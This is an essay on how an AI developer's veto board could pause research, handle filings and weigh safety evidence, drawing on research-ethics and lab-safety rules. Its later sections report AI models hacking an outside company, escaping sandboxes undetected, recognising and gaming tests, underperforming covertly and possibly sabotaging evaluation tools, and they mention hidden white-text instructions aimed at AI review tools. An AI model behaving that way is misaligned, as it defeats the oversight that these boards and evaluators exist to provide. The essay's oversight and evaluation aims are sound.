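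The new biological policy moved from a "list-based approach", with fixed triggers, to a "risk-based" one. An outcome counts as potential if people with the relevant expertise would expect it with "non-trivial likelihood", which excludes outcomes that are technically possible but highly unlikely. The risk-based approach covers organisms that no list mentions, but experts can disagree far more easily about what is non-trivial than about whether an organism is on a list. A charter can combine the two approaches by making certain test results trigger a review automatically and letting people refer anything else that worries them.

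Under the animal research rules in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Institutional Animal Care and Use Committee (IACUC)*, every member receives a list of proposed activities and may demand that the full committee review any of them. If nobody does so for a proposal, the chair assigns it to one qualified member, who may approve it, require changes or send it to the full committee, but may not refuse it. This means no single member can veto a proposal. There is no need to require reasons for a referral, because a mistaken one only takes up some meeting time. Reviewers at AI conferences can similarly flag a paper for ethics review.

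### Concerns raised while the work is under way

*Suspension or termination of IRB approval of research*, section 46.113 of the Code of Federal Regulations, allows an IRB to suspend or end its approval for noncompliance or unexpected serious harm. The IRB must state its reasons and promptly report the decision to the investigator, the institution's officials and the head of the federal department or agency. The section does not define "promptly" or specify who may act before the board can meet.

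Local policies have to fill that gap. The University of Arkansas for Medical Sciences's *Suspension or Termination of Approval for Cause* (2025) allows the chair, the vice-chair or an experienced reviewer, acting alone, to suspend a study urgently, but only if a report indicates an immediate risk of harm to "subjects or others". The board then receives a report of the suspension.

Section 2.31 of the animal welfare regulations requires animal committees to review concerns from the public or staff, and to investigate if warranted. A committee therefore cannot dismiss a complaint simply because it comes from outside the institution. Under Concordia University Wisconsin's short procedure, anyone may report a concern to the committee, which investigates and acts if necessary. A report of the concern, the investigation and any action then goes to the institutional official, the senior person responsible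 for the animal programme.

The committee has much less freedom to stop the work. It may suspend an activity only if the activity departs from the description the committee approved, and only after reviewing the matter at a convened meeting with a quorum. A majority of those present must vote for suspension. The institutional official then reviews the reasons with the committee, takes corrective action and reports to the Department of Agriculture's animal health inspectorate and any federal funder.

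These requirements protect researchers from a hasty decision by the chair, but an animal could suffer for days while the committee assembles a quorum. To avoid this delay, the University of Maryland's *Suspension of Animal Use Activities* (2024) lets the university's veterinarian immediately suspend activities that are inconsistent with adequate animal care, and lets the institutional official, acting alone, halt any animal activity.

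### Stop-work authority

The Energy Department's safety rules allow any employee of a contractor at the department's sites, which include national laboratories, to stop work on discovering that employees are exposed to "imminently dangerous conditions or other serious hazards". The employer may not retaliate, but the worker must act "in a justifiable and responsible manner" and follow the site's approved procedure. Workers may also decline their own tasks if they reasonably believe that the task poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical harm and that the usual reporting process would take too long.

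At Jefferson Lab, a nuclear physics laboratory in Virginia, stopping work is a responsibility as well as a right. The *Stop Work and Re-Start for Safety Program* applies to everyone on site and covers conditions that merely "appear to pose a hazard". It also covers restarting the work, which a drafter can easily forget. If nobody has authority to lift a stop, work halted over a minor concern can stay halted as long as work halted over a serious one.

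The federal rule protects workers, so it would not help a researcher who saw an AI system harming people outside the laboratory. An AI developer would have to extend the authority to cover those people. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that in July 2026 models from OpenAI inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. OpenAI later said it could have reacted sooner to prevent the hack. Waiting for a board to meet would have been too slow in this case, though the incident does not establish that anyone at OpenAI lacked the authority to stop the models.

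### The unilateralist's curse

The more people who can stop research, the more likely it is that one of them will do so by mistake. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a general version of this problem. Suppose that several people can each take some action alone, and that they all want what is best for everyone. Each estimates the action's value with some random error. The action goes ahead if even one of them thinks it worthwhile, so the decision depends on the most optimistic estimate instead of the average one. Similarly, the winner of an auction is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's value.

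If each of N people has an independent probability p of mistaking a harmful action for a beneficial one, the probability that at least one of them acts is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

In one of their examples, the action's true value is −1, and the errors in people's estimates of it are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Each person then has about a 16 percent chance of thinking the action worthwhile. With four people, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 50 percent.

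In the reverse case, any one person can block an action, so the decision depends on the most pessimistic estimate. Bostrom and colleagues cite the UN Security Council, where each of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. The same formula applies to research vetoes if p is the chance that someone mistakes an acceptable project for a dangerous one.

If a company has 200 staff and each has a 0.5 percent chance per year of raising a mistaken alarm, the chance of at least one such alarm in a year is 1 − 0.995^200, or about 63 percent, and the average is one a year. If any employee could veto a project, the company would lose an average of one acceptable project a year, at least until an appeal succeeded. If an employee could order only a three-day hold, mistaken alarms would delay an average of one project a year by three days.

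The 63 percent figure assumes that employees make mistakes independently. Several employees may misread the same test result, so mistaken alarms would tend to come in clusters. More years would then have no mistaken alarms, but the average would still be one a year.

Allowing many people to raise an alarm also makes the company more likely to notice a real danger. Suppose, again with invented figures, that ten people are close enough to a project to see a problem, and each has a 20 percent chance of recognising and reporting it. The chance that at least one of them does so is 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89 percent. If only one safety officer can raise the alarm, the chance is 20 percent. It is therefore better to let many people start the process and to limit what each can do alone.

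Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position would act alone less often. They could follow it by sharing information and reasoning with the others before acting, or by each assuming that they are the most extreme member of the group and adjusting their estimate accordingly. In the second case, an employee considering a veto would ask how likely they are to be right if everyone else who has seen the research thinks it is safe. Few people could do that calculation well under pressure. A provisional hold makes it unnecessary by giving the board time to compare the employee's view with other people's.

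*The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* disputes the principle. It argues that unilateral action has usually been beneficial and that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly support them. If so, blocking other people's initiatives does more harm than the model suggests, which is another reason to keep one-person stops short. The model also assumes that everyone has good motives, but rivalries and grudges would cause more false alarms.

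### Writing the provisional hold

The procedure should specify who may order a hold and on what grounds. The Energy Department's "reasonable belief" test is sensible because it requires some basis for the alarm but not proof. The number of people needed to order a hold should depend on the size of the organisation. With the same error rate, a company of 2,000 would average ten mistaken holds a year, and it might reasonably require a second signature from a colleague or an on-call safety officer. That would prevent some mistaken holds, but a hesitant colleague could also delay a justified one.

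The order should stop as little as possible. The University of Nevada, Reno's *Suspensions or Terminations of IRB Approval* (2019) bars a suspended study from enrolling participants, giving them research drugs or procedures, or collecting or analysing identifiable data, but allows treatment that participants need for their safety. In an AI training run, engineers can usually save a checkpoint, a copy of the partly trained model, and resume from it later, so the main loss from a hold is idle hardware time. The order should tell engineers to keep the logs and leave security monitoring on, because the board will need the evidence.

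A drafter can borrow the sequence of events from the Energy Department's compliance orders, which the Secretary of Energy can use to stop a contractor's work. The order must identify the problem, the required action and the reasons. It takes effect immediately unless it specifies another date. The contractor has 15 days to ask the Secretary to withdraw or change it, but must normally obey in the meantime. In a three-day hold, the proponent needs to be able to object on the first day. The chair and one other member could lift the hold early if it rests on an obvious error, such as the wrong project name.

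Every hold needs an expiry time, and the drafter must decide what happens if the board has not met by then. If the research resumes automatically, the board has a strong reason to meet, but members who favour the project could stay away to prevent a quorum. If the hold continues, one person has in effect vetoed the research. A reasonable compromise lets the chair and one other member extend the hold once, for a fixed number of days and with written reasons. The limit should be in hours, because a three-day hold that starts on a Friday evening may leave the board only one working day to meet.

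Even a short hold can have the effect of a veto if it makes the authors miss a conference's submission deadline. At Google, according to the employees' figures, most internal reviews of papers took place right before the deadline. The procedure could let authors submit a paper on condition that they withdraw it if the board later vetoes it. That would not be safe if the manuscript contained the dangerous information, because the conference's reviewers would read it.

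The procedure also needs to cover voluntary pauses. Marywood University does not count a halt as a suspension if the investigator or sponsor started it. This encourages researchers to stop when they notice a problem, since doing so keeps a suspension off their record. But a board could avoid its duty to give reasons and report the matter by persuading a researcher to stop "voluntarily". To prevent this, the procedure should require the board to record every pause it requests.

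### The intake form and the deadlines

A short form helps the board to act quickly and makes different cases easier to compare. The Energy Department's rules again provide a model, in their requirements for requests for a binding interpretation. The applicant must give contact details, state the facts, attach supporting documents, identify the relevant rule and the question, and explain the argument. A form for starting a veto could ask for:

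- the project, and the specific activity that worries the filer
- what the filer saw or learned, when, and where the evidence is
- the harm that might result, who would suffer it and how soon
- the ground in the charter, if the filer knows it
- what the filer wants, such as a review, a change to the project or an immediate hold
- any personal interest in the outcome
- whether the board may reveal the filer's name to the proponent.

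Only the first three items should be compulsory. An engineer who sees a model attacking another company's servers should not have to look up the charter first. In an emergency, a phone call should be enough to start a hold, with the form to follow within a few hours.

Anonymous filings need their own rule. The Department of Energy's *Job safety and health* (2024), a workplace poster, tells workers that they may request an investigation anonymously. Anonymity lets people file who would otherwise say nothing, but the board may be unable to ask them questions unless the filing system allows replies. An anonymous filing could start a review, but a named person, such as the chair, would have to take responsibility for a hold.

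A workable timetable might give the board's office one working day to acknowledge a filing and two to decide whether it falls within the board's scope. If there is a hold, the proponent should receive the written reasons the same day, and the board should meet before the hold expires. Without a hold, the board could have two or three weeks to meet. The filer should be told the outcome in writing, even if the board takes no action, because staff who never receive an answer are less likely to report the next problem.

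### Repeat and bad-faith filings

If each of 200 employees could order a three-day hold on the same project, together they could stop it for 600 days. The procedure should therefore allow only one hold for each set of facts, whoever orders it. A later filing on the same project could start another hold only if it contained new evidence or concerned a different danger. The office should still record repeat filings, because independent reports of the same problem are useful to the board.

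Mistakes and bad faith need different treatment. Most false alarms will come from people who were wrong, and if the company punishes them, others will keep quiet about real dangers. Bad faith should mean that the filer knew a statement was false, or used the process for a purpose unrelated to risk, such as delaying a rival's paper. The board, not the filer's manager, should decide whether the filer acted in bad faith, and only after hearing from the filer. Someone who abuses the process could lose the right to order holds alone but keep the right to file a concern, since they may still notice something important.

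### Protection from retaliation

Staff who challenge a project may risk their jobs, and US law gives AI workers little protection. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) explain in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that ordinary whistleblower laws cover reports of lawbreaking. Much of what a veto board considers, however, is dangerous but legal. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, had risked nearly $2 million in OpenAI equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

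The main federal proposal is the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, introduced in May 2025, which would prohibit employment discrimination against people who report "AI security vulnerabilities or AI violations". According to Legisletter's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, the bill would cover reports to Congress, the Justice Department or the employee's own boss, and workers who suffered retaliation could get their jobs back with double back pay. Protection for internal reports would matter most to someone who files with a company's board. The bill was still in committee in June 2026.

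California's AI safety law, SB 53, includes whistleblower protections, but Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies and weakened the safeguards. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* describes a bipartisan draft that would stop states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, though it is unclear whether that would include whistleblower rules.

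A company can promise more than the law requires. Its employment contracts could protect anyone who files a concern, orders a hold or gives evidence to the board in good faith, even if they turn out to be wrong. They could also exempt reports to the board from confidentiality agreements. It is harder to prove why somebody lost their job. Sayidali and colleagues cite a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said her objections had nothing to do with the dismissal and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee. She denies the accusation, and an outsider has almost no way to tell who is right.

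One remedy is to require that, for a year after an employee files a concern, an outside board member review any dismissal or demotion of that employee before it takes effect. The company would have to show that it would have taken the same action without the filing. Managers could still dismiss the employee for misconduct or poor work.

### The request to pause cryptography research

In early December 2026 the New York Times reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), the US government's code-breaking agency, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, says the agency made the request some weeks earlier and wanted any further work confined to a small team that coordinated closely with it. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, also reports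 that the administration asked AI companies to pause, after they told it of unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. He says it is unclear whether all the companies paused.

In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They had reported the weaknesses to the government, restricted access to the findings and decided not to publish their methods. The companies did not mention a request to pause or announce a pause, and they argued that slowing legitimate research would not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. Three days later, the NSA disputed the reports and said that it was not slowing AI (Barrett, 2026).

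Neither the government nor the companies have published a procedure for such a request, so the public does not know exactly what the agency asked for, under what legal authority, for how long, or who at each company decided how to respond. VandeHei approves of the government's approach but compares its wider, largely hidden scrutiny of unreleased models to "a secret regulatory regime". He reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models. A company that depends on the government's goodwill in this way may find it hard to treat a request as optional.

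There was good reason for some secrecy, since a detailed public account could have helped attackers find the weaknesses. Bostrom and colleagues note the same difficulty with shared deliberation, where disclosing the relevant information can itself be dangerous. But secrecy also caused confusion. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) report in *The world is not ending* that seemingly mixed messages from government and industry left even cybersecurity experts unsure how serious the threat was.

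A company could keep the findings secret and still have a public procedure for handling government requests to stop research. It would treat such a request like any other outside filing, unless the agency cited a legal power to give an order. The agency would submit a written request naming a responsible official, the research it wanted stopped and a proposed end date for the pause. The chair could order a provisional hold, and board members with the necessary security clearance could then review the evidence. After a fixed delay, the company could publish the date of the request, the board's decision and the length of any pause without describing the weaknesses.

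## Reviewing the evidence

Once a case is open, the board needs a file of the documents and data on which it will decide. The proponent should compile most of it, because they have the data and the board can hold them to what they wrote. If a colleague raised the concern, the file should include their statement unedited, so that the proponent does not summarise the case against the project.

### What goes into the file

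Clinical researchers know roughly what an IRB expects: a study plan, a consent form, proof of the investigators' qualifications and the results of earlier tests. AI developers have no settled equivalent, but METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, has obtained some of the right documents by asking for them. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) lists what Anthropic supplied in addition to a risk report, including an internal review of the report, some results of internal monitoring and the questions from a staff survey. An AI developer's file could contain:

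- the activity that needs permission, the model version and the planned dates
- the serious harms that could result, and the safeguard against each
- every relevant test, including those that failed or that the team abandoned
- the place where the board can find the raw records, such as transcripts of what the model did
- incidents and near misses in earlier work on the same system
- objections that colleagues raised, with the proponent's answers
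- the parts that an AI system wrote, ran or checked.

The item about tests is the easiest to abuse, because a team can mislead the board without writing anything false if it runs 20 tests and submits only the best five.

A staff member should check that the file is complete before anyone judges its substance. The check needs a deadline of perhaps two working days, and the office should ask for everything missing in one message. Otherwise an office that dislikes a project can delay it by repeatedly asking for more information.

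The primary reviewer then writes a report. It should list the claims the proponent's case depends on and state whether the reviewer checked each one against a record or took the proponent's word for it. When the reviewer presents the case at the meeting, members can see how much of it depends on the proponent's word. If there are two reviewers, they should finish their reports before comparing them.

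The board should call in an outside expert whenever no member knows enough to spot an error in the main evidence. It should give the expert specific questions to answer in writing. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic asks that outside evaluators understand how tests of frontier models can go wrong and hold no equity in the company, and a board could ask the same of its experts.

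Experts and reviewers also need more than summary scores. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes a test of hacking ability that its staff had accidentally made impossible to solve. In trying to cheat, the model went as far as running code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's own systems. A table of scores would have shown only a failed task, which looks reassuring in a test of dangerous abilities.

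The board needs the right to see the transcripts, data and code behind any result, and to order new tests at the proponent's expense. Without some limit, a hostile member could order tests indefinitely. A fair limit is to require any member who demands a test to state the question it would answer and how the answer could change the decision.

### The 2009 undercover test

A complete application can still contain false information. From January 2008 to March 2009, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for the US Congress, tested how IRBs handle such applications. *Human Subjects Research* (Kutz, 2009), testimony to a House subcommittee, describes the test. Investigators invented a company, a researcher and a device to help women heal after surgery. The device matched several of the FDA's published examples of "significant risk" products. The investigators forged a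 CV and a medical licence, left parts of the study plan vague, and sent the application to three private IRBs that they chose because they required little initial paperwork.

The Scientist's *Trial safety lacking, says GAO* identifies one board as Coast IRB. The board asked for little more than a consent form in simpler language, then approved the study unanimously. Its minutes describe the device as "probably very safe".

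The other two boards asked for things that the investigators could not produce. One wanted the results of animal tests it had seen mentioned, and the other wanted the diagram on which the surgeon would record the incisions. GAO withdrew the study before either board took its review further, but a member of one later said that his board had voted unanimously to reject it. He called the study the riskiest thing he had seen there.

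Coast's worst mistake was believing a statement that the FDA had already cleared the device for sale. Its members took the supposed clearance as evidence that they needed no further risk assessment. A quick search of the FDA's public database would have turned up no clearance. Coast also never saw the animal studies, telephoned the company or confirmed that it existed.

None of the three boards detected the fraud or questioned the CV or the licence, and all three dealt with the company only by email or fax. The two stricter boards stopped the study because they asked for the evidence behind its safety claims. That request would have worked equally well against an honest but careless applicant.

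According to CenterWatch's *IRB Uncovers Congressional 'Sting' Operation*, Coast said it discovered the fraud itself on 6 March 2009. In April the FDA sent Coast a warning letter listing five "serious violations", and the board soon announced it was closing, as CenterWatch's *Coast IRB to Close in Wake of GAO Investigation* reports.

GAO also set up a fake IRB with a website and a mailbox, and advertised "Fast Approval!" A real company sent it a plan to add a clinic to a trial involving invasive surgery. HHS registered the fake board and approved the fake company's formal promise to follow the federal rules, without checking the facts in either application. HHS officials told GAO that three employees handled about 600 such forms a month and checked that they were complete.

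Three boards, chosen for their short forms, are too few to show how often IRBs approve bad studies. But the case suggests that a reviewer with little time should start with any claim that would excuse the project from further scrutiny. In AI, the usual claim of this kind is that an earlier assessment still applies. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes one example, in which Anthropic argued that its finding of very low risk also covered future models within a specified scope. This may well be reasonable, but a board should confirm that a new model falls within that scope before it skips the rest of the review.

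### Who has to prove what

Even after reviewers check every claim, the evidence may not settle the question, so the charter has to assign the burden of proof. If the proponent has it, the board vetoes the project unless the proponent shows that it is safe enough. If the challenger has it, the project goes ahead unless the challenger shows that it is dangerous. Strong evidence leads to the same decision under both rules, so the choice matters only when evidence is thin, as it usually is for new research.

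The Common Rule in effect places the burden of proof on the investigator before a study starts and on the board while it is running. An IRB may approve a study only if it determines that the investigators have minimised the risks and that the remaining risks are reasonable, so doubt counts against approval. To suspend a running study under section 46.113, the board must identify noncompliance or unexpected serious harm, so doubt then favours letting the study continue. The burden returns to the investigator at the next continuing review.

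The proponent is usually better placed to bear the burden of proof because they designed the work, hold the data and can run another test, while a worried colleague may have only a few log entries. The main objection is that nobody can prove research harmless, so a board that insists on proof will veto everything new. It is better to address this by stating a standard of proof, meaning how convincing the evidence has to be, than by moving the burden.

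The standard can follow from the costs of the two possible errors. Let p be the probability that a project is dangerous, H the harm from a missed danger and C the cost of a false stop. A veto does less expected damage than an approval when p × H is greater than (1 − p) × C, which is the same as:

p > C / (C + H)

If a missed danger would be 19 times as bad as a false stop, the board should veto any project that has more than a 5 percent chance of being dangerous. Members can seldom quantify either harm with much confidence, but they can usually tell whether a missed danger would be a little worse than a false stop or enormously worse. That is enough to justify requiring stronger evidence of safety for an experiment on pathogens than for an opinion survey.

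METR (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, in which Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, automating research and development. Part of Anthropic's evidence was a staff survey. METR thought that the survey had too few respondents and that its questions were too coarse to reveal much, and it found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative. METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests, though it would probably have disagreed without that evidence.

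If a board had been deciding whether to permit the model's use, the outcome would have depended on who had the burden of proof. The board could have withheld approval until the better evidence arrived if the burden was on Anthropic, but if it was on a challenger, the use would have gone ahead at once and the conclusion would have been right only by luck.

A charter can divide the burden of proof by stage. The proponent would carry it before work starts. Anyone asking the board to stop work already under way would first have to show a credible danger, and the proponent would then have to answer it.

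### The rule of three

Proponents often support a claim of safety with a series of tests in which nothing went wrong. Suppose that a model fails each test with probability p, and that the tests are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in n tests is (1 − p)^n. The highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean record, at 95 percent confidence, is the one that would produce such a record only 5 percent of the time:

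(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

If a model passes n tests without a failure, the 95 percent upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and the 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 300 tests without a failure, the true rate could still be about 1 percent, which would mean 1,000 failures a day if staff gave the model 100,000 tasks a day. Lowering the bound to 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 tests without a failure. A single failure in the 300 tests raises the bound to about 1.6 percent.

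The rule also shows how the burden of proof can decide a case. A charter might require a failure rate below 0.1 percent, and the file might contain 300 tests with no failures. If the proponent must prove that the standard is met, the result is a veto, because the data are consistent with failure rates of up to 1 percent. If the challenger must prove that the standard is not met, the result is an approval, because no test has failed.

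Reviewers should ask how many of the tests were independent. If a team ran ten prompts 30 times each, and the model responds to a given prompt in much the same way every time, the results provide closer to ten tests' worth of evidence than 300.

### Models that recognise a test

The bound holds only if the model behaves in the tests as it will in use. Unlike a drug in a trial, a language model may recognise that a scenario is artificial. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) compares this with psychology experiments, in which people who know about the test conditions change their behaviour. A model might underperform on purpose, or seem better behaved than it is, to make its release more likely or to avoid further training.

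AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that in 96 percent of cases in one test, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which checks whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The institute also found that models sometimes behave differently when someone is monitoring them, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026).

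Suppose a model passes all 300 tests but suspects that it is being tested in 96 percent of them. In the worst case, it behaves well whenever it suspects a test, so only the other 12 tests provide information about its ordinary conduct. Twelve clean tests are compatible with a failure rate of up to 22 percent. The actual rate may be lower, since the model may have behaved just as well without any suspicion. But the proponent cannot tell from the 300 results which is the case, and so cannot use them to claim that the failure rate is at most 1 percent.

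Counting the tests in which a model mentions its suspicion may not be enough either. *where we are on evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that researchers examined the internal workings of an earlier Mythos model and found that it recognised tests with no sign of this in its written reasoning.

The lack of an alarm from a monitor is weak evidence too. AISI told models to break out of simulated sandboxes, closed environments that limit what a model can reach, while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Mythos 5.2 got out undetected in 45 percent of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models. 凤凰网 notes that the 45 percent figure leaves out the 64 percent of runs in which the model refused, so it escaped undetected in about 16 percent of all runs. The version tested had its safeguards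 switched off, and the monitor caught nearly every escape that needed the most complex steps. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report on these tests, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than they expected.

In response, a board can ask the proponent to run tests with realistic data and tools, because inconsistencies can reveal a test to the model, as AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) explains. It can also ask for separate results for runs with and without signs that the model suspected a test. Records of real use are better still, where they exist. The board can also require a margin for error, as the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI does. Apollo Research (2026),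 a firm that tests models for deception, summarises the code as requiring developers to build safety margins into their decisions about acceptable risk and to minimise the risk that a model deceives its testers.

Sometimes the right finding is that the tests are uninformative. According to a passage from Anthropic's system card that Ivanov quotes on LessWrong, Apollo tested early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 in January 2026 and saw no egregious misalignment. But the model remarked so often on possibly being in a test that Apollo did not expect to learn much without substantial further experiments. A board in that position has no evidence of danger and little evidence of safety, so it has to decide according to who bears the burden of proof.

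### Stopping rules set in advance

Some evidence arrives only after the research has begun. Data monitoring committees, which watch clinical trials, therefore decide in advance when they will look at the results and which results would justify stopping the trial. A committee without such a rule may keep waiting for more data while patients come to harm, or may end a good trial because of bad results that occurred by chance.

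Repeated testing makes false alarms more likely. If a treatment has no effect, a single test at the 5 percent level will wrongly indicate an effect in 5 percent of trials. If the committee applies the same test five times, at equal intervals, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 14 percent. The chance would be 23 percent (1 − 0.95^5) if each test used separate data, but each includes the patients from all the earlier ones, so the results tend to agree.

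Statisticians correct for this with stricter significance levels. In 1977, Stuart Pocock proposed that a committee use the same stricter level at every look. In 1979, Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed that it start with an extremely strict level and relax it as data accumulate.

| Look | Uncorrected | Pocock | O'Brien–Fleming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1.6% | 0.0005% |
| 2 | 5% | 1.6% | 0.13% |
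| 3 | 5% | 1.6% | 0.8% |
| 4 | 5% | 1.6% | 2.3% |
| 5 | 5% | 1.6% | 4.1% |
| Chance of any false alarm | about 14% | 5% | 5% |

The O'Brien–Fleming boundary suits a committee that does not want to stop a trial because of results from a few early patients. It is less suitable for detecting harm, because it makes stopping at the first look almost impossible. Committees can therefore set a separate, looser boundary for harm. In 2002 a committee recommended stopping a US trial of hormone therapy in 16,608 women after about five years, when breast cancer cases crossed the boundary set for that harm.

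For an AI training run, the developer and the board would agree beforehand on which checkpoints to test, which tests to use, who runs them and what result triggers a hold. Suppose the previous model misbehaved in 1 percent of simulated tasks, and staff will test five checkpoints of the new model on 300 fresh tasks each. If the new model is no worse, they should see about three bad results per checkpoint. If seven or more triggered a hold, the chance of a false alarm would be about 3 percent at each checkpoint and about 15 percent over the whole run.

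Raising the trigger to eight cuts that 15 percent to about 6 percent but makes the rule less sensitive. If the true rate of misbehaviour rose to 4 percent, the chance of catching it at a given checkpoint would be 91 percent instead of 96 percent. Clinical statisticians guard against false alarms because a trial that stops early rarely restarts. A developer might reasonably prefer the lower trigger, since engineers can resume a training run from a saved checkpoint within days.

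Unlike a patient, a model can be trained to pass a test, so the training team should not see the test tasks. Later checkpoints may also be better at recognising a test, so the board should not treat a fall in bad results as an improvement if the model shows more signs of suspecting a test. Nobody should be able to change the trigger after a bad result. The board could allow changes only in writing and only before staff run the next test.

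### Evidence that the board may not see

Developers sometimes withhold evidence because it would help competitors or attackers. Outside reviewers may still be given access to it, as METR was at Anthropic in 2026, although METR had no power to stop anything. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent 11 weeks at the company, held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them.

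The public cannot check that conclusion. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR had kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers could see where they had to take METR's word.

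A board that read only the public version of Anthropic's August risk report would not have known how close the company thought AI had come to doubling the pace of its research. According to that version, AI had sped up the research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below a factor of two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that a factor above two seemed plausible. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models were low, but thought that the models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold.

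People disagree about how much of this secrecy is acceptable. Anthropic argues that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, and that deep access for a few evaluators is the best substitute. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that evaluators should publish as much of their underlying evidence as they can. She says outsiders may have to trust that an evaluator is not lying, but should not have to trust its judgement on hard scientific questions. If evaluators publish only verdicts, outsiders will find it difficult to tell a rigorous evaluator from one that the company chose for being friendly. Cotra was writing about public reports, but members who rely on one cleared colleague have the same difficulty.

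A veto board needs better terms than METR had. The proponent should not be able to redact anything the board reviews. If the institution must restrict some material, at least two members should read it in full and tell the others, in writing, which conclusions depend on it. Evidence that no member has read should not count in the proponent's favour. Restrictions on what the institution may later publish about hazardous findings should not limit what the board sees.

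The terms should also cover checks that the proponent abandons. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities before METR had reached any conclusion. There may have been a good reason, but a board should be able to insist on a check that the parties have agreed to, or treat its cancellation as missing evidence. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. Board members would face less of this risk if the charter gave them a right of access.

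### Evidence prepared by AI

AI systems now do much of the work of preparing an evidence file. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that developers used Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex to help debug the tools for evaluating those same models, and warns that a misaligned model could sabotage the tools.

A monitor may miss some attempts by models to cheat. AISI built one for its evaluations, revised it several times and checked it against examples that people had identified, but still treats the resulting counts as minimums.

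If an AI system openly refuses to run a test, the board knows that the test is missing. Covert underperformance is more dangerous because the board can mistake it for a good result. If a model searches for flaws in a safeguard without full effort and finds none, the file will show no flaws, even though a thorough search might have found some.

The proponent should keep the full logs of any AI system that ran tests or analysed results, and the board should have people or another developer's model repeat a random sample of the work. Staff can also plant faults in the material before the AI system examines it. If the system reports only 12 of 20 planted faults, the board should assume that it also missed a substantial share of the real ones.

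Boards may want their own AI tools. In *Development of Application-Specific Large Language Models to Facilitate Research Ethics Review*, Sebastian Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025) propose language models trained on IRB literature and an institution's own records. Such a model could screen applications before review, prepare a preliminary analysis and compare a case with earlier decisions, leaving the critical judgements to people. Porsdam Mann and colleagues acknowledge that members might rely on it too heavily, and they call for pilot studies. Their proposal is not yet evidence that the tools improve decisions.

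Completeness checks are the safest first use of an AI tool, because a clerk can quickly confirm that a document is missing. An AI summary of the evidence is riskier, because members who read only the summary cannot notice what it leaves out. A proponent could also hide instructions to the tool in the file, for example as white text on a white page. The primary reviewer should therefore read the original documents and write down an opinion before seeing the tool's output.

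An institution can use GAO's method to test both the tool and the members. Once or twice a year, someone outside the board could submit a fictitious project with a few serious defects, such as a false claim of prior approval or a test result with no data behind it. Members should know that these tests take place, but not which project is fictitious.

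## Running the meeting

An IRB can refuse research only at a meeting of the full board. The order of business affects who speaks, what members notice and whether the decision is valid.

### Notice, papers and agenda

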